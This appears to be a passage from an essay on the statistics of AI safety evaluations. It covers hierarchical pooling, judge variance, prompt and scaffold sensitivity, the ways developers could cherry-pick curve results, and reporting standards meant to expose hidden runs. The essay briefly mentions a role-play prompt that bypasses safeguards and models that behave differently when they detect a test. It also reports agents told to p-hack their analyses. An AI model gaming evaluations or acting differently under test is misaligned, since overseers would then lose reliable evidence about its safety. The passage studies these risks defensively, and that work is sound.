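A hierarchical model also changes the estimate for each prompt. Suppose the average safe rate across prompts is 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 points between prompts. The tester ran prompt A on 900 requests and got 84 percent, but ran prompt B on only 20 requests and got 75 percent. Partial pooling moves each result towards the average, and moves it further when there is less data behind it. The weight on a prompt's own result is

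(variance between prompts) / (variance between prompts + sampling variance).

For A, the sampling variance is about 1, so the weight is 16/17 and the estimate is 84.4 percent. For B, the variance is about 45, so the weight is 16/61 and the estimate is 86.1 percent. B no longer looks like the worse prompt, because 5 unsafe answers in 20 could easily be due to chance.

Pooling is sensible if B is one more ordinary prompt. But if B contains a role-play that bypasses the system's safeguards, it does not belong to the same population as the other prompts, and pooling has hidden the most important result in the test. After pooling, the 95 percent interval for B runs from about 79 to 93 percent, which excludes the rate the tester observed.

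Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. In its simplest form, the number of correct answers in domain d follows

correct_d ~ Binomial(n_d, p_d), with logit(p_d) = θ_d and θ_d ~ Normal(μ, σ).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and σ measures how much domains differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47 percent on 1,257 coding questions and 84 percent on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average across all questions is about 78 percent, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two domain scores, with an interval that spans both. This estimate describes the uncertainty better, although weighting the domains equally is still a choice about how to calculate the headline number.

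The framework is designed for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, since a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Luettgau and colleagues tested four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for general assistants, with 10 attempts at each task. On most tasks, a model passed either all 10 attempts or none. The researchers compared three regressions using WAIC, an estimate of how well each would predict new data. This comparison is valid because all three regressions describe the same responses. Prompts can't be compared this way because different prompts produce different responses.

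The winning regression gave each task its own success probability and included reasoning effort. Luettgau and colleagues take its win over the null model as evidence that effort matters, but the null model also lacked the separate task probabilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of effort. The estimated effects are more direct evidence. More effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and helped o1 on all but the hard tasks.

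The priors matter more when samples are small. In the Claude example, the prior gives a 95 percent probability that σ is below about 0.2, which is roughly 5 points for scores near 50 percent. The real gap between the domains was 37 points. Thousands of answers override such a prior, but 20 might not. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what the priors imply before fitting the model, and they point out that critics can at least see an explicit prior.

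Their rule for equivalence is riskier. They treat two systems as performing equally well if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A very small test produces a very wide interval, so a developer could claim to have shown that a new system is as safe as the old one by barely testing it. The margin that Gringras registered in advance avoids this problem because a wide interval does not satisfy it.

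### 50,760 verdicts on 141 responses

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the method, under the name Total Evaluation Error, to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. MLCommons funded the work. Four AI systems each answered 36 requests, which produced 141 usable responses. Three judge models marked each response eight times under every combination of five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures, for a total of 141 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 8 = 50,760 calls.

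The judges called 94 percent of the responses safe, and most of the variation came from the few borderline cases. The variance of the average score had these main sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Overall leniency of the judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Interaction of item and judge | 16.7% |
| Interaction of prompt and judge | 12.4% |
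| Prompt wording on its own | under 0.5% |

The shares are different for a single verdict, where the interaction of item and judge is the largest component, at about 44 percent of the random variation, or 87 percent on the log-odds scale. Averaging over 141 items partly cancels out disagreements about particular items, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a judge who is lenient about everything. To interpret a quoted share, readers therefore need to know whether it refers to one verdict or to the average.

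Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. The full set of prompts, judges and repetitions would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost. The shares in the table are enough to reproduce the 49 percent and to project other designs, leaving out the smaller components:

| Change from one prompt and one judge | Cost | Cut in standard error |
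|---|---|---|
| Unlimited items | unlimited | 10% |
| Three prompts | 3× | 17% |
| Three judges | 3× | 39% |
| Three prompts and three judges | 9× | 49% |

Adding two judges would therefore help far more than adding any number of items. But using more capable judges may not help. In a supplementary test on 24 items, the item-judge interaction accounted for 61 percent of the variance when three frontier models served as judges, compared with 24 percent for the original panel.

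In Messing's simulation, intervals that accounted only for variation among items contained the true value 42 percent of the time with 20 items and 7 percent of the time with 2,000. These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate its usual size, because Messing rescaled the variances to make the effect of each omitted source visible. With data from Chatbot Arena, coverage fell only to 78 percent at 2,000 matches.

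Averaging over judges and prompts also reduces how much a developer can gain from selective reporting. On the same Arena matches, the expected gain from submitting 27 equally good variants and reporting only the best was 56 rating points with one judge and one prompt, and 32 points with three judges and five prompts.

These methods don't show which judge is right. Three judges could share a bias and produce a narrow interval around the wrong answer. Testers who also have human verdicts can estimate a judge's bias alongside the evaluation result, using the regressions in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025).

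### Which prompts count as the population

The five wordings in the AILuminate result were instructions to the judge, which is an analysis choice. The systems under test never saw them, so the result doesn't show how a different request would have changed their behaviour, and it isn't evidence that prompt wording hardly matters in safety tests.

The wordings were also narrow, since Claude Haiku 4.5 produced them by paraphrasing a seed instruction. Messing warns that such paraphrases may resemble one another more than instructions that researchers wrote independently, in which case the study understates how much wording matters. The choice of which prompts to include can also change the result substantially. On MMLU, accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four prompts, and all the prompt terms together made up 2.7 percent of the variance. A fifth prompt lacked the instruction to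 answer with a letter, so many responses ran into the token limit. Messing excluded it because all variants had to keep the same answer format. Including it and scoring the truncated answers as wrong would have raised the prompt share of the variance to 70 percent.

Habba, Arviv and colleagues explored a much larger population of prompts in *DOVE*. They varied five features of multiple-choice prompts: the wording, the options' labels, separators and order, and whether the prompt includes solved examples. Combining these gives 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 versions of each question. The public dataset holds more than 250 million responses from small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

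Changing one feature of the prompt could move average accuracy by more than 10 points. Adding solved examples made the models less sensitive but did not solve the problem. In the most extreme case, OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored from 1 to 99 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, depending on the prompt.

That range is probably due largely to the order of the options, because one of the six orders always puts the correct answer first. A model that tends to pick the first option would score near 100 percent on that version and near zero on others. No tester would choose that order for a real evaluation, so the range is a poor guide to how much ordinary prompts differ. The effect of wording alone is more relevant, and it was about 8 points for the model Mistral.

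Habba and colleagues also found that a benchmark's original prompt often gives an unrepresentative score. In 35 of MMLU's 57 subjects, Mistral's score with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average across prompts. A developer that reports only the score from the original prompt may therefore report an unusually high one without searching for it.

Researchers disagree about which prompts count as samples from the same population. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a basic prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and one that imitates document retrieval as samples from a broader set of common strategies. Messing would treat a switch to chain-of-thought as a separate factor, because it can change what the test measures. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, calls the definition of an admissible prompt "a substantive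 decision, not a technical one".

The same decision arises for judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measures reliability as the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences between systems, where 0.8 is the conventional minimum. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability can rise no higher than

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²),

where σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the variance from judges favouring different systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, this ceiling is 0.600 for a population of nine judges that includes a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 for the six current models among them. Reaching 0.8 takes 25 judges in the first case and 5 in the second. Having judges compare two responses instead of grading one raised the ceiling to 0.986, but the response shown first then won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same response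 shown second.

### Three scaffolds chosen by hand

Scaffolds are even harder to treat as a sample than paraphrases. Paraphrases are arguably interchangeable, but scaffolds differ in their tools, their instructions and how much of the question each call receives. Testers also pick a few they know.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, nevertheless treat scaffolds as random draws in an analysis of 22 agent benchmarks. They use the same kind of reliability coefficient that Gringras calculated for a combined safety score. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models, meant to hold across scaffolds, ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Even unlimited tasks would have added at most 0.097, because their ceiling is

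σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/n_a),

where σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MA² is the variance from models suiting different scaffolds, and n_a is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal and there are two scaffolds, the ceiling is 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67.

This is good evidence that more tasks cannot replace more scaffolds, but the exact coefficients are much less certain. The nine benchmarks with the most data have only two or three scaffolds each. With three draws from a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation runs from about half to six times the observed value. Hardy and colleagues therefore combine data across benchmarks and rely partly on priors. They describe their population as contemporary evaluation and orchestration systems, and say that this choice limits what the results can support.

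Treating Gringras's three scaffolds as random draws can hide a harmful one. Their measured effects were −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points, so the estimated average effect of a scaffold is −3.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −12 to +6. A developer could report that scaffolds have "no significant effect on safety", although the data clearly show that one of the three, map-reduce, does harm. The wide interval is reasonable for scaffolds in general, but a company about to deploy map-reduce needs the estimate for that scaffold.

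The model is also a weak basis for claims about rare failures. If prompts average a 90 percent safe rate with a standard deviation of 4 points, a normal distribution implies that only 0.6 percent of them fall below 80 percent. A handful of prompts is too few to test whether the tail follows that distribution.

Messing counts agent scaffolds as prompt variants, which fits poorly with the requirement that variants keep the reasoning level and answer format constant, but the results are still informative. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the published intervals separate 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's intervals, which allow for differences between six scaffolds, separate none.

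### The same data under three methods

The sycophancy results for Claude Opus 4.6, which did much worse under map-reduce than in the other three configurations, make it possible to compare the methods directly. Treating the 500 answers in each configuration as independent, the three methods report the following:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Specification curve | Four estimates from 32.2 to 50.2 percent, with a median of 48.1 |
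| BMA of two regressions, with one common rate or four separate rates | Odds of about 33,000 to 1 for separate rates, so the four estimates stay almost unchanged |
| Hierarchical model | An average of 44.7 percent (interval 31 to 58), and a range of 16 to 74 for a new configuration |

The specification curve displays the low result without testing whether chance could explain it. BMA rules out chance as the explanation for the differences, but doesn't predict the result for a fifth scaffold. Only the hierarchical model does, and its prediction is wide because four scaffolds provide little information about another.

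The model's separate estimate for map-reduce is 33.1 percent, close to the raw figure because pooling only slightly changes an estimate based on 500 questions. Readers will not see this estimate if the developer publishes only the average.

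## Which cherry-picked claims still get through

A curve or an average describes only the specifications on the developer's list. A developer that wants a favourable result can therefore choose the list instead of choosing among finished results. It can also choose the priors, or the runs behind each point. None of the published numbers has to be false. At least five routes stay open, and they need different remedies:

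| Route | What readers see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out an unfavourable scaffold or benchmark | A complete-looking curve | A rule that derives the list from the claim, and outsiders who can add to it |
| Adding near-copies of favourable specifications | A majority of harmless results | Grouping the copies, and releasing every result |
| Choosing convenient priors | A small averaged effect | Priors registered in advance, with the unaveraged estimates beside the average |
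| Hiding runs | A curve whose points are all slightly too good | A complete log of runs that an outsider can search |
| Tuning the model to the listed configurations | A flat, safe curve | Configurations chosen after the model is final |

### Missing rows and extra copies

In Gringras's study, map-reduce was the only scaffold that substantially lowered scores on average. A developer that didn't test it could have published all its results and truthfully said that the scaffolds it tested made practically no difference on average. Leaving out TruthfulQA would have worked just as well, since most of the loss under map-reduce came from that benchmark.

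The best protection is a rule that derives the list of scaffolds from the claim. If the claim is about a product, the list should include every scaffold the developer ships or recommends to customers. If the claim is about agents in general, the list should also include scaffolds that other people built. The developer should name each option it considered and dropped, and explain why. No such rule can make a developer disclose a scaffold it tested in private.

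Padding the list of specifications with near-duplicates is easier to spot, but only for readers who check more than the headline result. Suppose 12 specifications estimate how a new scaffold changes a system's safe rate, and the estimates are −9, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, +1, +2, +2 and +3 percentage points. Eight of the 12 show harm, and the median is −3.5. The specification that gave +1 counts a response as unsafe if a judge scores it above 70 out of 100 for harmfulness. The developer then adds ten specifications that differ from this one only in the cutoff, which runs from 71 to 80, and each also gives about +1. Now 14 of the 22 specifications show no harm, and the median is about +1. Adding just five of these near-duplicates would have been enough to move the median above zero.

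Simonsohn and colleagues' rule against redundant specifications forbids this, but someone has to enforce it. In the lower panel of the chart, 11 columns would differ in only one row, so a careful reader could average those 11 results and count them as one, which restores the median of −3.5. Slightly reworded prompts are harder to recognize as copies, because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a model will respond to them the same way. The developer should therefore group similar options before seeing any results and report the median with and without the grouping.

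The joint test doesn't solve the problem, because the median that the analyst tests is now the result of one harmless specification. The test will probably miss the harm in the other eight. Shuffling the scaffold labels does account for the overlap between the copies, so the copies can't create a false finding of harm.

Padding also affects BMA, though enough data can overcome it. Suppose the 12 specifications are regressions on the same outcome with equal prior probabilities. The ten copies lower the prior weight on harm from 67 to 36 percent. If the data favour each harmful regression over each harmless one by 10 to 1, the copies lower the posterior weight on harm only from 95 to 85 percent. If the data don't favour either kind, the posterior weight on harm stays at 36 percent.

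### A prior that shrinks the harm

A developer can shrink an averaged effect without changing the list of models. Suppose a regression estimates that a scaffold lowers the safe rate by 4 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from −7.1 to −0.9 points. BMA averages this regression with one that assumes the scaffold has no effect, giving each a prior probability of 50 percent.

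The analyst also needs a prior for the size of the effect, here a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. If s is the standard error and z is the estimate divided by s, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is approximately

√(1 + τ²/s²) × exp[−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²)].

Here z is −2.5. The result depends heavily on τ and on the prior probability of no effect:

| Standard deviation of the prior, τ (points) | Prior probability of no effect | Posterior probability of no effect | Averaged effect (points) |
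|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 16% | −3.0 |
| 50 | 50% | 58% | −1.7 |
| 50 | 80% | 85% | −0.6 |

A prior with a standard deviation of 50 points is so wide that it penalizes the model that includes an effect, though choosing it sounds open-minded. A developer could report the loss of 0.6 points in the last row as the result of a cautious analysis that "allows for model uncertainty".

The developer can remedy this with little extra work by registering both priors before the test, repeating the analysis with several other priors, and reporting the original estimate of −4 points next to the average. Readers who see both numbers will at least ask why they differ. These steps don't fix an average that weights whole configurations by their marginal likelihoods.

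### Five runs behind every point

Responses vary from run to run, so a developer can make a curve look better by running each configuration several times and keeping the best result. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the best of five independent runs is on average about 2.3 points (1.16 standard deviations) above the true score. If the developer runs scaffold B five times in every configuration and scaffold A only once, each difference on the curve moves about 2.3 points in B's favour, which is enough to make a true loss of 2 points look like a slight gain.

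The curve also makes the results look more reliable than they are. The best of five runs has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 2 for a single run, so the scores for scaffold B will vary less than honestly reported scores would. Readers have no way to discover the other four runs, because every specification is on the chart and every score comes from a real run.

Engineers who rerun only the configurations with disappointing results create the same bias, even when they act in good faith. They remove it if they rerun every configuration whenever they rerun one, and average all valid runs.

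### Training for the published list

Registering a public list of configurations lets the developer train the model on the listed prompts or fix only the failures that appear in the listed scaffolds. Suppose a system gives safe answers 96 percent of the time under each of the 30 listed configurations, but 85 percent of the time under comparable unlisted ones. The published curve will be flat at 96 percent and will overstate the system's safety under the unlisted configurations by 11 points.

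Testing on new questions under the same prompts and scaffolds would not reveal this. Someone has to draw new configurations after the model is final, preferably from a population that the developer agreed to earlier. If 20 percent of the configurations in that population expose a failure, ten random draws have an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them, and 20 draws have a 99 percent chance. An outside body can keep the list sealed until after the test so that the developer can't train for it, then publish it with a dated record showing that it was fixed in advance and nobody changed it.

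Canada's institute makes a similar case for benchmark questions in a post for *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, which also issued the July 2026 guidance. The institute proposes that testers keep a large part of each benchmark private, because developers may train on published questions or synthetic variations of them. It considers impartial third parties well suited to holding the private part. The same arrangement would work for prompts and scaffolds.

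A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report any signs of this in the model's responses, and warns that the absence of signs doesn't rule it out. If every configuration on a curve looks like a test, the whole curve can be too favourable. Private configurations help with this only if they resemble ordinary use.

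### How aims and beliefs shape a list

People who write a list of specifications usually know which answer they would like. Researchers can now measure the effect of such preferences by giving many AI agents the same data to analyse and changing only the instructions.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models. Each agent received one of three data sets, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and chose the covariates, exclusions and statistical model. The hypotheses concerned racial bias among football referees, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold more consistent political views. The researchers told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible, told others that it was plausible, and instructed others to look for supporting results. The most extreme instructions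 openly encouraged p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives the desired result.

Agents given the most extreme instructions declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than the sceptical agents did, depending on the data set. Most of this gap comes from the instruction to search. Agents that just read that the hypothesis was plausible differed only modestly from those that read that it was implausible.

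An AI auditor read the full record of every analysis and rejected a third of them. It rejected 53 to 57 percent of the analyses by agents told to find support, compared with 21 to 23 percent of the others. These rejections narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that giving agents an opinion was enough to shift their conclusions. The agents read a short paragraph that gave them an opinion, for example for or against immigration, and were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten specifications in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and chose one of the 100 to report. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, agents with opposite opinions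 tended to reach opposite conclusions. The gap between them was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposite opinions who had studied the same question. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes.

The long search may explain why the agents' beliefs mattered more here than in the study by Bertran and colleagues. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap grew as they saw results and decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. Reviewers of the final reports caught little of this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports, and a majority of human experts found none in 31 of 40.

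Miao and colleagues then drew a specification curve for the immigration question, using all 4,392 specifications that passed review from agents that were for immigration, against it or neutral. The estimates fell on both sides of zero, and 71 percent were negative. One of the most important choices was how to measure immigration. Specifications that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive estimates, while those that used the total number of immigrants tended to give negative ones. The odds of using the flow were 2.2 times as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration agents. A curve built from either group's specifications alone would therefore have leaned towards that group's view, even though every specification on it could pass review.

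These agents varied only the analysis of fixed social data. A developer testing an AI system can also vary the prompts and scaffolds, so it probably has more room to steer the list of specifications. Each agent's 100 specifications cost about $1.68, so a developer could cheaply generate several complete lists and publish the one it prefers.

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the m-value, that measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could have chosen. It is twice the share of specifications with results at least as extreme as the reported one, counted in whichever direction gives the smaller share. If 3 of 120 specifications are at least as favourable as a developer's headline figure, the m-value is 2 × 3/120, or 0.05. In the human studies of immigration, they found that 13.5 percent of the reported analyses had an m-value below 0.05. Choosing analyses at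 random from the agents' curve would have given 5 percent.

They read this as a sign of selective reporting, but it could also mean that human researchers make different choices from AI agents. The m-value also depends on who draws up the reference list. If the developer adds ten near-copies of its headline specification to the 120, the m-value rises from 0.05 to 2 × 13/130, or 0.20, and the result no longer looks unusual. The m-value is useful for checking a developer's claim against someone else's list, but much less useful when the developer also wrote the list.

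### What selection could have done to 294 replications

A Tilburg University group (Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues, 2023) used real human data to measure how much selection can distort results. *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse* covers ten projects in which many laboratories had repeated a psychology experiment under a shared, preregistered plan. The projects contain 211 samples, or 294 if each outcome counts as a separate study. The group calculated what the laboratories could have reported without a plan. It varied only the rules for excluding participants and scoring questionnaires, but a typical study still had thousands of possible results.

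If every laboratory had reported its most significant result in the predicted direction, the pooled effects would have risen by 0.1 to 0.48 standard deviations for outcomes measured on a scale. The largest increase, from −0.03 to 0.45, was in an experiment on whether people cooperate more when they have to decide quickly. The most influential choice in that experiment was whether to drop participants who broke the time rule. Whether participants follow the rule probably depends on which rule they were given, so dropping those who broke it can introduce post-treatment bias, and the choice also gives laboratories an opportunity to select the result they prefer.

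However, in 205 of the 294 studies (70 percent), none of the possible analyses gave a significant result in the predicted direction, so selection could not have produced one. In the other 30 percent, at least one analysis did. That is far more than the 2.5 percent expected by chance if there were no effect and each laboratory ran one planned test. The analyses also overlapped heavily because they all used nearly the same participants. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues warn that selection may be easier when the analyses have less in common, as when researchers switch to a different outcome. New prompts and scaffolds are closer to that case because they produce new responses.

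Larger samples didn't protect against cherry-picking, because the spread of results within a study had almost no correlation with the number of participants (the median correlation was 0.09). Three standard corrections for publication bias also failed to improve the inflated estimates.

The same choice also had different effects in different laboratories. In two replications of a willpower experiment that followed the same protocol, the accuracy cutoff for the main task changed the result most in one, and the rule for outliers did in the other. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues attribute such differences mostly to chance and conclude that a multiverse analysis of one sample may not replicate in the next.

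For safety evaluations, this means one curve is weak evidence about which choices matter. A developer might find in a pilot test that the choice of judge makes no difference and leave it out of the main curve, but the judge could still matter on the new questions. If one option appears to cause all the bad results, that pattern may also be noise. The developer can check by randomly splitting the questions into halves and drawing a curve for each. If the same option moves the estimates in both halves, the pattern is more likely to be real.

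### How far the remedies reach

Registering the list before the first run prevents a developer from choosing specifications after seeing their results. The study by Miao and colleagues suggests that this would help a great deal, since the agents' opposite opinions had almost no effect until they began to see results. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result, so the detailed plan had left them little room to steer the estimate. That was a single example, and the agents could deviate from the plan if they saw a reason to.

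Registration doesn't guarantee that the list is fair or that the developer will follow it. A developer can privately test an earlier version, see which configurations look good, and then register those. Plans also change for legitimate reasons, but a dated plan lets readers see the change and judge it, as they can with Gringras's smaller curves.

Releasing the result for every cell, meaning every question under every specification, removes much of the advantage of padding and selective averaging. Readers can merge the near-copies, choose their own weights and run the joint test themselves, though only on the cells the developer releases. The files don't have to be large, since 30 configurations and 200 questions produce 6,000 responses, or 12,000 verdicts with two judges. Developers can't publish working instructions for weapons, but they can publish the verdicts with question numbers and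 give the text of the responses to a trusted outside body.

Letting outsiders control the list guards better against omissions. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) does this with AI agents. One agent lists the choices that a published study could have made, a second removes the invalid ones before anyone sees an estimate, a third runs the remaining specifications, and a fourth checks the code. The procedure produced 1,755 estimates from ten published studies. In five of the ten, the replication data did not support the original claim that the findings were robust. The papers never discussed most of the choices with the greatest power to overturn a conclusion.

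Outsiders also make mistakes and have preferences. In three of the ten studies, the validating agent rejected the option behind the paper's own headline result, so its judgement strongly influenced the verdict. Gao and Xiao's pilot study also shows how easily independence is lost. Their 150 agents kept disagreeing after written peer review but largely converged after seeing five highly rated reports, mostly by imitating them. In trial runs without strict isolation, some agents found and copied the work of others. For a safety claim, it would be wise to have the developer and a critic each nominate configurations without seeing the other's list, and to publish both sets of results.

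None of these three remedies can reveal a hidden run. To find one, a reviewer outside the evaluation team has to compare the published results with a complete log. Suppose a developer reports one run of 200 questions under 30 configurations, which needs at least 6,000 calls to the model. If the company's servers recorded 30,000 calls for this test, the reviewer should ask about the other 24,000. Some may be retries or attempts to fix a fault, and scaffolds make several calls per question, so the expected number has to include these calls. But an unexplained total of almost exactly five full runs would be hard to dismiss as evidence of hidden runs.

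### What the reporting standards ask for

Official and voluntary standards already call for developers to disclose much of what a reader needs to know about a configuration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. To comply fully, a developer must state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, how it prompted the model, and which tools, sampling settings and computing limits it used. It must also report results under important alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or say that it tested none. McCaslin and colleagues hope that reporting these alternatives will discourage cherry-picking.

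The standard's rule on the number of runs could let a developer leave out runs without disclosing it. The heading specifies the number of runs conducted, but the detailed rule requires only the number included in the reported statistics. A developer that ran a test 30 times and used ten of those runs could report "ten runs" and receive full credit. The standard encourages a plot of the results from all runs but doesn't require one.

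NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, contains voluntary practices for benchmark tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several that bear on cherry-picking. The draft discusses sensitivity analyses, recommends that evaluators document their settings, and suggests that they consider reporting results for each question as well as totals. It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want the draft to also call for repeated runs, reports of how much results vary between runs, and tests with reworded prompts.

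The international network's guidance recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the tested model and the judge, and label each run as a debugging, development or final run. An auditor would need those labels to account for 24,000 unexplained calls. But the guidance doesn't recommend publishing every run. It also doesn't cover agents, safeguard testing or propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave, and many safety claims rest on such tests.

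| Document | What it asks for about a configuration | Results under other configurations | All runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Version, safeguards, prompting, tools, sampling settings, limits | Yes, or a statement that there were none | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft, as Princeton University describes it | Documented settings | Sensitivity analyses | Not among the practices described |
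| Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Version, host, code, prompts, settings | A record of settings tried and discarded | Keep the logs, with no duty to publish them |
| Canadian post for the AAIMES Network | Version, temperature, prompts, conflicts of interest | No specific request | No |

The Canadian post suggests a way to handle sensitive logs. It distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public, what they can share with trusted bodies such as government institutes, and what only the developer needs. A developer could publish the number of runs and the scores, and let a trusted body inspect the transcripts.

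Current practice falls well short of even these requests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 percent of cases, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the token limit. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers couldn't compare it with anyone else's. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time. A missing temperature setting doesn't prove that anyone cherry-picked the result, but readers can't check without it.

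### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. This could close the gap that the standards leave if the evaluators' terms of access cover unreported runs.

To find hidden runs, an evaluator needs a log that the company's servers write automatically, because the team that chose which results to report can leave runs out of a log it writes by hand. The log should cover earlier versions of the model and tests by contractors. The evaluator must also be able to search it directly, since a request for "all relevant runs" lets the company decide what is relevant. The evaluator also needs permission to publish the number of unreported runs and whether they change the conclusion, even if the transcripts stay confidential. An evaluator who can see every run but may report only on an agreed set of results can't warn readers about the rest.

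Even a complete log doesn't always show why the developer discarded a run, and the developer could run tests on a system that the log doesn't cover. Checking the log against computing bills would make those tests harder to hide. The evaluator's independence also matters, so a report should disclose who paid for the work and who could edit the findings.

### A checklist for a curve report

A developer that supports a safety claim with a specification curve or an averaged result should:

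1. State the claim, the estimand, the exact version of the system and which safeguards were on.
2. Link to a dated list of specifications from before the first run, and explain every later change.
3. Give the rule that produced the list, and name the scaffolds, benchmarks, prompts and judges it left out.
4. Group near-copies, and show the result with and without the grouping.
5. Draw a separate curve for each estimand, with a joint test that uses a statistic chosen in advance.
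6. Publish the priors and weights behind any average, next to the unaveraged estimates.
7. Release the result for every question under every specification, and name the outside body that holds any sensitive transcripts.
8. Report how many runs took place in total, including repeated, failed and discarded ones, with the reason for each exclusion.
9. Add configurations that an outsider chose after the model was final, and mark them on the chart.
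10. Say who checked the run log, what they could search, who paid them and who could edit their report.
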